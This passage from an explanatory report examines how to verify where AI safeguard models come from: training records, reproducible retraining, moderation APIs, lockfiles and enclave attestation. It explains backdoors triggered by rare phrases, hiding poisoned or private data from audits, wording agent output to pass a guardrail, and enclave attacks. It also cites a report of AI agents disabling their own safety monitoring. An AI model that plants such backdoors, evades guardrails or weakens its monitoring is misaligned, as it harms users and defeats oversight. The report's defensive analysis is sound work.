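| The downloaded weights came out of this run | Yes, by hashing them |
| The safeguard misses 18% of harmful prompts | Only if the platform also ran the test |
| Staff labelled Dataset A correctly | No |
| Dataset B is harmless | No |
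| The people in Dataset B agreed to its use | No |

Larkfield could no longer use Dataset C in the run and leave it off the list. It could still merge Dataset C's messages into Dataset A before uploading it. The hash of the merged file would be accurate, but the description "60,000 synthetic prompts" would be false. An auditor would have to read the file to discover this, though the record would at least let them confirm that Larkfield had handed over the file it used.

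Larkfield could also train Oakbase 8B on Dataset C in its own offices, then upload the result to the platform as the base model. The platform would correctly record the hash of the uploaded file, which wouldn't match the hash of the real Oakbase 8B. Customers would notice only if they compared the two hashes. Vandendriessche and colleagues want future versions to link the records of successive models automatically, so that a customer could trace a safeguard back through each stage of its training.

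Such a record would help with the contamination tests discussed earlier. An assessor with access to Larkfield's datasets could search them for benchmark prompts, knowing that the search covered all the fine-tuning data, though not the data used to train Oakbase 8B. A record for WildGuard would also have shown whether Ai2 trained the published weights on the data it released.

A complete and truthful record doesn't make the data sound. If a contractor labelled every request for help with online fraud "safe", the platform would confirm that the file was in the right format, train the safeguard on it and sign an accurate record. The safeguard would then let fraud through. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned or biased data in a valid format will escape detection, because the platform doesn't check quality or intent. Careful inspection of each dataset can also miss poisoned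 data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data has little effect alone but can create a hidden backdoor when a developer combines it with clean data.

An in-toto layout could extend the record back to labelling, with a signature from the team or outside firm that did the work. If the fraud labels turned out to be wrong, Larkfield would know whom to ask, and whether anyone had changed the labels afterwards. People would still have to read a sample to find the wrong labels, as the annotators did for WildGuard.

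### A gate for incoming models

A signed training record helps only customers who check it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that a company put an automatic gate in front of its own systems, so that staff could not fine-tune or deploy a model that had not passed.

The gate checks for signed claims about how the publisher trained the model, including its data, code, settings and hardware. It also checks for claims about the release, such as the file format, the results of malware scans, and whether the model comes with its own program code. The training claims are attestations that follow in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a newer format than the link file. This prevents a supplier from presenting one model's good record as belonging to another.

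The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and logs the reasons. In one example from the paper, a team downloads a model that has no named signer and uses a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and reports what is missing and how to fix it, perhaps by converting the files to a safer format. If the company also loads the model in an isolated test environment and sees an unexpected network connection, the gate can block it.

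The paper sets out a position and a plan for experiments, but has no results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on compromised packages, malicious models from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. They will measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. They also plan to count false alarms on clean models, which will matter just as much because a gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on coverage.

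False alarms may be the main difficulty for safeguards, because very few safeguards come with signed training claims and a strict gate would quarantine nearly all the others. The gate can't produce missing evidence about training, so it depends on publishers using something like AIBoMGen. Unlike a training record or a scan, it can provide a log showing that every model a company uses met the company's own rules, or who approved an exception.

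### Scanning a finished model

Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a different approach in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*. Their team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory designed a long bill of materials and filled it in by hand for Meta's Llama 3.3 models, but many of the answers were unpublished or impossible to verify. The team then built the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which examines the finished model instead of documenting how its makers trained it.

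AIRS has 41 fields for information such as file hashes, hidden code, tokenizer changes and signs of a backdoor. Nathanson and colleagues tested it on a compressed copy of gpt-oss-20b, the base model for one of OpenAI's safeguards. AIRS accepted an intact weights file, blocked a file in a format that can run code, and rejected a weights file in which the team had changed one byte. All three results were correct, but the team reports only one file of each type.

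They also tested for contamination by measuring the probability the model assigned to each piece of text, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. On a sample of 30 items, the probe had an AUC of 0.646 in the contaminated condition and 0.512 in a control condition, where 0.5 is chance. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, it detected 50% of its targets in the contaminated condition, but also 26.7% in the control. Random guessing would detect about 5%, so the control result suggests that 30 items are too few for a reliable figure. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using the probes to decide which models need a closer look, not to approve or reject them.

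AIRS needs no help from the publisher, so it could examine the llamas-community copy of Llama Guard for unsafe files and suspicious behaviour even though nobody knows who uploaded it. AIBoMGen can't help with a model trained elsewhere, and Tan and colleagues' gate could only quarantine the copy or run similar scans. But AIRS can't reconstruct a training set from a model's weights.

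## Retraining a safeguard model to check its origin

No scanner can recover a training set from a finished model, but an outsider with the publisher's data, code and base model could retrain the safeguard and compare the new weights with the published ones. This kind of rebuild, applied to ordinary packages, would have exposed both of the May 2026 attacks. WildGuard looks like a good candidate for retraining because Ai2 released its safety data and anyone can download its base model.

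Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the test can't work for trained models. In their example, an attacker takes over a training cluster and releases a model with a backdoor. A suspicious customer retrains the model on clean machines and gets a different hash. But the hash would also have differed for a model without a backdoor, because two runs of the same training procedure give different weights. The customer can use the published hash to identify the file, but not to check how it was made.

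### Why the order of a sum matters

A standard 32-bit number in a computer keeps 24 significant binary digits. The number 100,000,000 fits exactly, but 100,000,001 would need 27 digits, so the computer rounds it back to 100,000,000. The same three numbers can therefore give two different totals:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000  =  0
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
```

Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) divides each sum among many small units that work at the same time, then combines their results. In some fast routines, each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on small differences in timing. The order can also change with the number of GPUs, or if the software uses a different routine for the same calculation.

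Most of these differences are far smaller than in the example and affect only the last digits. But each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a small difference early on affects every later step and can grow.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated the pretraining of a language model with 1 billion parameters, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. They then gave every copy the same kind of safety training and recorded how often it complied with each of 3,212 harmful prompts. Repeating everything the developers could control made the models only slightly more alike. The correlation between these runs' results was 0.844, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.814 for runs with different starting weights and a different data order.

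Gaps in the record can also prevent an exact rebuild. *TabOmics* (2026), which describes a small open model for biological data, reports that the published settings and random seeds won't reproduce the model's weights. The developers did not set up the GPUs to give repeatable results. For most training stages, they also left one of Python's random settings free to vary, so nobody can regenerate the exact synthetic data from the seeds.

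### How far the argument reaches

Cesarano and Monperrus's description of training as "inherently non-reproducible" fits the usual settings well, but engineers can make training reproducible by fixing the order of the sums if they accept slower training. Many machine learning programs have a deterministic mode that does this on one machine. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that small medical models trained twice on the same hardware had identical hashes.

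For large language models, much of the slowdown from deterministic training comes from attention, the calculation that relates each token to the others. According to *DASH* (2026), the deterministic mode of one widely used attention routine can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's scheduling method speeds up the slowest part by as much as 1.28 times. The paper also describes bit-identical training as increasingly standard in industry. Companies have a reason to use it even without outside auditors, because it helps them find faults in their own training runs. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan and ByteDance, compares runs bit by bit to find software bugs and hardware faults that would barely affect the averages.

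A deterministic run on the publisher's machine may still give different weights on a stranger's. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a model that avoids this problem. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps and get the same bits, whether they use an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. This required several changes:

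- The software adds numbers in the same order on every type of hardware.
- It always rounds twice when calculating a × b + c, the operation that changed the hashes in Liu and Tsai's rebuilds of quantized models.
- It treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero, because Apple's GPUs already do.
- It computes each random number from the seed and a position, instead of using the GPU's own generator.
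- It keeps the training data in one fixed order, however many GPUs share the work.

The published run took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, so few people could repeat all of it. Gensyn therefore published a hash for every step and proposes that many volunteers each check some of the steps. Together they would have to cover a large share of the run, because a backdoor can take very few poisoned examples. If an attacker tampered with ten steps, volunteers who checked 1,000 steps at random would have about a 12% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If they checked half of all the steps, the chance would be 99.9%. They would also have to run Gensyn's proprietary library, which makes the check less independent.

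Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, used an earlier version of the library and worked out what to do when two parties train the same model and get different results:

1. Each party saves its progress at intervals and gives a referee the hashes.
2. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes differ.
3. Both parties repeat that stretch of training and save hashes more often, until they have narrowed the difference to one step.
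4. They compare hashes within that step to find the first calculation that differs.
5. The referee performs that calculation and sees who was wrong.

With 20 saved points in each round, the parties repeat less than 6% of the training, and the referee needs very little computing power. The method identifies the correct result as long as one party is honest. If Larkfield had secretly trained on Dataset C, for instance, its hashes would start to differ from a customer's at the first batch containing one of those private messages. A cryptographic proof of correct training would remove the need for a second party, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training.

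Other researchers have found ways to get matching results without fixing the order of the sums on every machine. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer records its rounding decisions and shares them with an auditor, who can then get identical results on a different type of NVIDIA GPU. The experiments included GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the rounding instead. Some new chips can train with 4-bit numbers, whose products have so few digits that a 32-bit total can usually hold their exact sum. If nothing needs rounding, the order doesn't affect the result. In one training run, 24 binary digits were enough for 99.2% of the results. The software checks for the exceptions and calculates them exactly by a slower method.

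The overheads below are relative to faster, less repeatable versions of the same training. These baselines differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Source | What the researchers repeated | Hardware | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* | Training of small medical models | Same hardware each time | About 1% with a custom routine, 20–30% with the general setting |
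| Arun and colleagues | Training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | NVIDIA GPUs | About 60% |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 200 training steps of an 8-billion-parameter model | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 12–77%, depending on model and input size |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Individual steps of a complete pretraining run | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | About 400% |

Gensyn gave up some quality, among other things, to make its training repeatable. It trained its model on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. Gensyn's model averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. A company competing to build the best general-purpose model is unlikely to accept that loss of quality.

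### Repeating a fine-tuning run

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, considers bit-exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". He accepts that demanding it of a trillion-parameter model would be unreasonable at 2026 prices, and would start with small, specialised models. Safeguards fit that description well. A rebuilder can download the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

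The amount of computing grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose WildGuard's 86,759 training items average 500 tokens and Ai2 went through them twice, which makes about 0.087 billion tokens. Compared with Gensyn's model, and with all figures in billions, the work would be

(7 × 0.087) / (1.61 × 400) ≈ 0.001.

At the slow speed of Gensyn's repeatable method, that is about 30 GPU-hours, which a university or a small company could afford without any volunteers. If it rented the same type of GPU as the publisher used, an ordinary deterministic mode might be enough. One pass through WildGuard's data in batches of 128 would take 678 steps, which is also manageable given that Rhyner and colleagues matched 200 steps across two makers' chips.

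Nobody appears to have published a rebuild of WildGuard. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reused its data but added written reasoning to the examples and started from a Llama model instead of Mistral's, so the results don't show where Ai2's weights came from.

Someone who retrained Ai2's safeguard model today would probably get different weights and be unable to say why. To reproduce the weights, they would need the order of the training examples, the software versions, and the type and number of GPUs. Even a complete record would not be enough if Ai2 trained without deterministic settings, because Ai2 itself couldn't repeat such a run exactly. Publishers have to decide whether to use these settings before training starts.

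Making a training run repeatable need not involve much work. vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains how to repeat a training run of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by uninstalling one fast attention package, turning on the deterministic options in two programs, and setting three environment variables. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats fixing the random seed and making a run repeat bit for bit as separate goals.

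A publisher could then train the model twice before release and compare the hashes. Doing this might have helped the GuardNet team, which set aside a checkpoint it couldn't guarantee to reproduce, catch the problem earlier. Hatta suggests that a neutral organisation could also retrain open models and publish the resulting hashes, as volunteers already do for the packages in Debian, a free operating system.

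If an independently retrained model matched the released safeguard, that would be excellent evidence that the published data and settings produced the safeguard, with no hidden examples added during fine-tuning. It would not be evidence about the base model.

### Hashing every step except training

Publishers that can't make training repeatable can still make the steps around it checkable. Cesarano and Monperrus consider this the most practical approach. Outsiders repeat the deterministic steps and compare hashes, while the publisher provides an attestation for the training alone. For Larkfield Guard, the division might look like this:

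| Step | Can an outsider repeat it exactly? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Dataset A with a language model | Usually not | Signed record and hash of the result |
| Remove duplicates and split the text into tokens | Yes | Repeat the step and compare hashes |
| Fine-tune the base model | Only with special settings | Attestation from the training platform |
| Convert the weights to another file format | Yes | Repeat the step and compare hashes |
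| Quantize the weights | Yes, if Larkfield records the compiler settings | Repeat the step and compare hashes |

Anyone who repeated the conversion step would detect whether an intruder had altered the weights during it. But an intruder on the training machines would still get a valid attestation, so customers have to trust the training step, where an attacker could most easily hide a backdoor.

Generated data adds a second step that is hard to repeat. Even with random sampling turned off, a language model can answer the same prompt differently. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, traced this mainly to batching. A server processes prompts in groups, and the group's size changes the order in which numbers are added. The company's replacement routines, called batch-invariant kernels, gave identical answers in 1,000 runs of a Qwen model. Hatta puts the slowdown from the original kernels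 at about 61.5%, which the team behind the SGLang software later reduced to about 34%. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends the idea to models split across different numbers of GPUs.

Larkfield could use these methods if it generated Dataset A on its own machines. No one can use them to recreate WildGuard's labels, because GPT-4 runs on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI has changed it over time, so an auditor has to treat the labels as a fixed file. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

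### Comparing the behaviour of several rebuilds

An auditor can also retrain a safeguard several times using the same recipe and check whether the published model behaves like the retrained ones. Hatta proposes that publishers declare a "reproducibility budget" in advance, specifying how much difference is acceptable and which statistical test to use.

Total scores are a poor basis for this comparison. Two safeguards that each get 90% of prompts right can disagree on 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different prompts. When Han, Rao and colleagues trained six base models on WildGuard's data, the average F1 on public tests of harmful prompts ranged only from 85.9 to 87.0. Comparing scores is therefore unlikely to reveal that a publisher named the wrong base model.

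Comparing answers prompt by prompt reveals much more. When Chang and colleagues gave the same base model its safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, the correlation between the two results was 0.984. Answers to 50 random prompts identified the right pretraining run among 75 candidates 98% of the time. These were chat models that all went through the same type of safety training, so the method might work less well on safeguards. Some evidence suggests that safeguards are stable too. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports generally small differences in F1 between safeguards trained with three different seeds, including some trained on WildGuard's data. However, it compares scores, not individual verdicts.

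Suppose an auditor retrains Larkfield Guard five times with different seeds, then gives 10,000 prompts to the five rebuilds and the published model. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Comparison | Same verdict, on average | Different verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One rebuild with another | 9,820 (98.2%) | 180 |
| Published model with a rebuild, if Larkfield's account is true | 9,810 (98.1%) | 190 |
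| Published model with a rebuild, if Larkfield used other data | 9,650 (96.5%) | 350 |

With 10,000 prompts, the number of disagreements would typically vary by about 13 depending on which prompts were drawn. The difference between 180 and 190 is small enough to come from the choice of prompts, but the difference between 180 and 350 is far too large.

The published model could still come from an unusual run of the same recipe. If it were a sixth run alongside the auditor's five rebuilds, there would be a 1-in-6 chance that it was the one least like the others. The auditor would need 19 rebuilds to lower that chance to 1 in 20. At 30 GPU-hours each, these would take 570 GPU-hours, which is realistic for a safeguard, but retraining a large general-purpose model that many times would not be.

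The choice of prompts matters as well. Han, Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard without its 1,888 prompts from real users, about 2% of the data. F1 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations, fell from 70.8 to 60.5. On WildGuard's own test set, the score for harmful prompts fell only from 88.9 to 88.7. An auditor who used only that test set could have missed that an entire data source was absent.

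### A fault in one input out of a million

Suppose Larkfield Guard has a backdoor that makes it label any prompt containing a certain odd phrase as safe, and that one ordinary prompt in a million contains the phrase. The expected number of such prompts in the auditor's test is

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01.

There is a 99% chance that the test contains no prompts that trigger the backdoor. The auditor would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, the backdoor would be almost impossible to notice. If the rebuilds normally disagree on 1.8% of prompts, the backdoor would add about three disagreements to the roughly 54,000 expected in a test of that size.

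The phrase is rare only in ordinary users' prompts. An attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt and get past the safeguard every time.

A bit-for-bit rebuild would expose the backdoor if Larkfield, or an intruder, had left the poisoned examples out of the published data, because even one changed weight gives a different hash. If the examples are in the published data, every rebuild will learn the same backdoor and the hashes will match.

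## Hosted moderation services and proof of which safeguard ran

A developer who downloads a safeguard can hash the file and test the same file again next year. Other safeguards run only on a company's server. The developer sends text to the server and gets scores back, and the company can replace the model at any time. Two well-known free services of this kind are OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

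### What the two services disclose

OpenAI released its current moderation model, built on GPT-4o, in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The model accepts text and images and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the sources of the training data in one paragraph, which lists public internet data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic examples. The document gives no total size or hash for the data.

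It does give a test result for each category, from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. The measure is AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds (1 is perfect). Customers therefore can't tell from these scores how much harmful content the service misses at the threshold they use. The tests date from the model's release, so they cover no newer datasets.

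Jigsaw has published more about Perspective, which scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw says in *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* that it shared its evaluations, training data and benchmarks. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, found no account of who labelled the data. The review cites a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders could measure that difference but could not tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts. Another study cited in the review found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from the service's documentation.

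| | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | General description | Partly public |
| Fixed version that customers can request | omni-moderation-2024-09-26 | None |
| Updates | Continuous upgrades planned | Retrained, sometimes without notice |
| Status in early December 2026 | Active, no retirement listed in November | Closes on 31 December 2026 |

OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists two names customers can use to request the model: the dated version in the table, called a snapshot, and the alias omni-moderation-latest. Hartmann and colleagues overlook the snapshot when they criticise OpenAI for offering only the alias, but their concern about the alias is fair. In its guide to the endpoint, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration.

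OpenAI's sample code uses the alias. The model field in its sample response also contains the alias, so a stored response like that one wouldn't show which version produced it. The original snapshot was still the only one available in May 2026, so OpenAI may not have changed the model since 2024, but a customer who uses the alias can't confirm this.

A snapshot also lasts only as long as the company keeps running it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in April 2025 that it would retire its older text moderation models, including a numbered snapshot and an alias called text-moderation-stable, and removed them that October. Developers who had chosen thresholds for those models had six months to choose new ones, which is the minimum notice OpenAI promises for generally available models.

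Developers can also ask OpenAI to return moderation scores along with a generated answer. If the moderation step fails, the response can contain an error in place of the scores, and the model still writes its answer. As with Microsoft's content filter, the developer's code has to check for the error. If the application shows the answer as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete, when the user may already have read it.

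### Old texts, new scores

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found that silent updates can change published results. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, they sent old texts to Perspective again and compared the new scores with the published ones.

RealToxicityPrompts is a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had scored the prompts by September 2020 and counted 21,744 as toxic, meaning they scored above 0.5. Rescoring the same prompts in February 2023 gave 11,676 toxic ones, a fall of 46% (the text of the paper reporting the rescoring gives 49%). Because the prompts were identical, the change came from the scoring service.

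The updates also affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models. HELM scored each model's answers only once, when it added the model, so models added at different times could be scored by different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the answers in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, and these changes moved 24 models up or down the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

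Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. The developers of UDDIA, a detoxification technique, copied the scores for competing techniques from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything with one version of Perspective, UDDIA's toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it compared less well with the other techniques than before. Jigsaw kept an announcement list for Perspective updates but warned that it couldn't cover all of them and that scores might change without notice.

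Nobody will be able to repeat this exercise after December. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare a successor with Perspective on those texts. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave annotators.

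Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks rescore a fixed control set of texts whenever they add a model. Customers of a hosted safeguard could do the same every week. If an update changed the verdict on 1% of texts, a control set of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Comparing scores instead of verdicts would be more sensitive, because retraining usually shifts many scores slightly. However, tiny differences can also come from how a server groups requests. Customers could use a control set to detect a change, but they couldn't use it to determine what changed or why.

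### A lockfile for the whole system

Programmers use a lockfile to avoid surprise updates in ordinary software. It lists the exact version of every package a program uses, usually with its hash. Anyone who installs the program from the lockfile gets the same packages its developers tested.

Cesarano and Monperrus point out that AI systems have no file recording which model, prompts, thresholds and guardrails were tested together. An operator writes prompts to suit one model, chooses thresholds from that model's scores, sets up guardrails around the requests the model tends to refuse, and tests the combination. If a supplier then changes its model, the operator is running a system that nobody has tested. The operator can restore its own earlier prompts and settings but not the supplier's earlier model.

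Such changes are also hard to diagnose. In one of their examples, a system that answers questions from a collection of documents starts giving worse answers. Within the same two weeks, its operators had re-indexed the documents, tightened a guardrail and edited the system prompt. Response times and error rates look normal, and nothing in the logs connects a bad answer to any of the three changes.

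Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile that covers the whole system. For the online shop that uses Larkfield Guard, the invented safeguard from earlier sections, it might need only five lines:

```
main model    assistant-2026-10-01      hosted, no hash
safeguard     Larkfield Guard 8B 1.2    sha256 91c4e7...5b0a
policy        shop-policy 3.1           sha256 c7d204...11fa
threshold     0.5
filter code   filter.py 2.4             sha256 2f88ac...d013
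```

The shop can hash this file and tag every response with the hash, which changes if any line of the file does. When customers report bad answers, the shop can sort those answers by tag to see whether the problem began with a particular change. Cesarano and Monperrus also want software to detect shifts in the responses themselves, such as a sudden drop in refusals, and match them to the list of changes.

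The first line is the weak point because the shop must trust the supplier's claim that the dated name still refers to the same model. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest contracts in which suppliers commit to fixed versions, backed by cryptographic evidence of what they are serving. Users of a free service have little power to negotiate such a contract.

### A threshold that moves from 0.5 to 0.8

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 prompts a week, of which 200 are harmful. Larkfield Guard gives each prompt a score, and the shop blocks those that score 0.5 or more. The scores in a typical week might look like this (the numbers are invented):

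| Score | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 36 | 9,408 |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 50 | 294 |
| 0.8 or more | 114 | 98 |

The safeguard misses 36 harmful prompts, or 18%, and wrongly blocks 392 harmless ones, or 4%. An employee tired of complaints about blocked questions then raises the threshold to 0.8. The safeguard now misses 86 harmful prompts, or 43%, but wrongly blocks only 98 harmless ones.

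Complaints fall by three-quarters, so the change looks like an improvement. But Larkfield's published error rates no longer apply, even though none of its own files have changed. The weights still have the hash 91c4e7...5b0a, Larkfield's signature is still valid, and the training record is still accurate.

The shop's lockfile would show the change on its fourth line, and every response after the change would carry a new tag. If the shop also logged the scores, it could pick out the 344 prompts a week that passed only because of the new threshold and have someone read them. Without tags, it might notice that blocked prompts had dropped from 556 to 212 a week but could easily conclude that customers were behaving better.

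The shop should also require a signature from a second person before the filter accepts a new lockfile. There is good reason to log and sign changes to settings, because AI agents might make them as well as employees. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

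### Protected hardware and remote attestation

Tags help the shop investigate its own system, but they are weak evidence for anyone else. The shop could attach the tag for a threshold of 0.5 to every response while running the filter at 0.8 or not running it at all. Outsiders need evidence that the shop can't produce on its own.

A trusted execution environment, also called an enclave or protected hardware, can provide some proof of which safeguard ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it as an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so even the operating system can't read it. The hardware also computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software that starts inside.

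Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check that measurement. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the process for a public program that receives an input x and produces a response r:

1. The program starts in the enclave, and the hardware records its measurement, m.
2. The program processes x and produces r.
3. It computes d = Hash(x, r), which ties the input and the response together.
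4. The hardware signs a statement containing m and d. The signing key belongs to the platform, and its certificate leads back to the chip maker or cloud company.
5. The user checks the signature, calculates the measurement expected from the public source code, and compares it with m. The user also hashes x and r and compares the result with d.

If the shop altered the program, m would change, and if it altered the response afterwards, d would no longer match. The user has to know the expected measurement, either by calculating it from a reproducible build of the program or by getting it from someone they trust to publish the right value.

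The hardware measurement has to include the threshold. If the program reads it from an outside file that no one hashes, the shop can raise it to 0.8 without changing m. *KNOX* (2026), a system for AI agents, deals with a similar problem by signing the policy along with the user's prompt and the applicable regulations, so nobody can later swap in a more permissive policy. It also signs each model call and each decision to allow or stop an action.

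### Proof that a test took place

A signed test record, like the one in the section on unfamiliar prompts, still depends on the publisher's honesty. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, replace the publisher's word with an attestation. Their method also helps when a company won't share its model and an auditor won't share its test questions:

1. The company and the auditor each check that the enclave is running the agreed software.
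2. The company sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test code and questions the same way.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and a public log stores it.
5. When users later send prompts to the model in an enclave, they receive proof that its hash matches the one in the log.

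An auditor could use this to test a closed safeguard on private prompts, and the company could not train on the prompts or substitute a better model for the test. A provider like OpenAI could also use it to attest to the hash of its moderation model without releasing the weights, and customers would see immediately if the hash changed.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, which had no access to a graphics processor:

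| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's figure of 21.7 is the ratio for an ordinary processor without the enclave, so most of the extra cost came from doing without a graphics processor. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the full version scored 58.9%, so an attested score for one would not describe the other. The method from Schnabl and colleagues lets a company prove in an enclave that the compressed copy came from the full model. They expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times with suitable graphics processors.

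In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used such hardware, an Intel processor with NVIDIA's H100, and reported less than 11% overhead for common operations. They say they aimed for low overhead relative to the same protected hardware without attestation, so the figure probably excludes the overhead of the protection itself.

The system can attest to fine-tuning and quantization as well as tests. A training dataset may be too large for the enclave's memory, and training programs usually read it in random order from an ordinary disk that an attacker could alter. The system therefore hashes each item as the program reads it and combines the hashes so that their order doesn't affect the total.

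### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues built a system that lets an AI agent's developer prove that a stated guardrail checked a response. The guardrail and its configuration are part of a public program that runs inside an enclave. The developer loads the private agent into that program, which controls everything the agent receives and sends. The developer's instructions to the agent stay secret because the user needs to check only the public program.

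In tampering tests, verification caught all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the attestation and all 100 changes to the response. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Producing the attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five thousandths of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, but still less than $5 a day.

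One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, did not run inside the enclave. The program sent each text to an outside company's service and used the verdict it returned. The attestation therefore proved that the program had requested a verdict from Llama Guard 3, but not which weights produced it. If the company had substituted a different model, every proof would still have been valid. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that users must decide whether to trust such services. To close this gap, the developer would have to run the safeguard's weights inside protected hardware and include their hash in the attestation.

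A valid proof also doesn't make a response safe. In the experiment, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe texts, so the system could have issued genuine proofs for many harmful ones. A dishonest developer could study the public guardrail and instruct the agent to word its answers so that they pass. The agent might also break out of the public program if it had a security flaw, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text that can't run as code.

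### Trust in the chip and its owner

All of these proofs depend on whoever makes the hardware or runs the platform. Jin and colleagues rely on Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on Intel and NVIDIA, and they exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider.

In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed a physical attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that they placed a small device between a computer's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic, and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker could run AI programs outside NVIDIA's protection while appearing to run them inside it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also control the operating system's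 core.

These requirements would stop most outside attackers, but a company that runs a safeguard on its own servers already has physical access and controls the operating system. The attestation is supposed to show that this same company is honest, so it is more convincing when the company rents the hardware from a cloud provider that has no reason to help it cheat.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that users can choose which result to trust. An attacker would have to break every type of hardware to fake all the results. But each additional type also holds a copy of the model and the test questions, so breaking any one type could expose both.

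## European law and engineering rules for components of unknown origin

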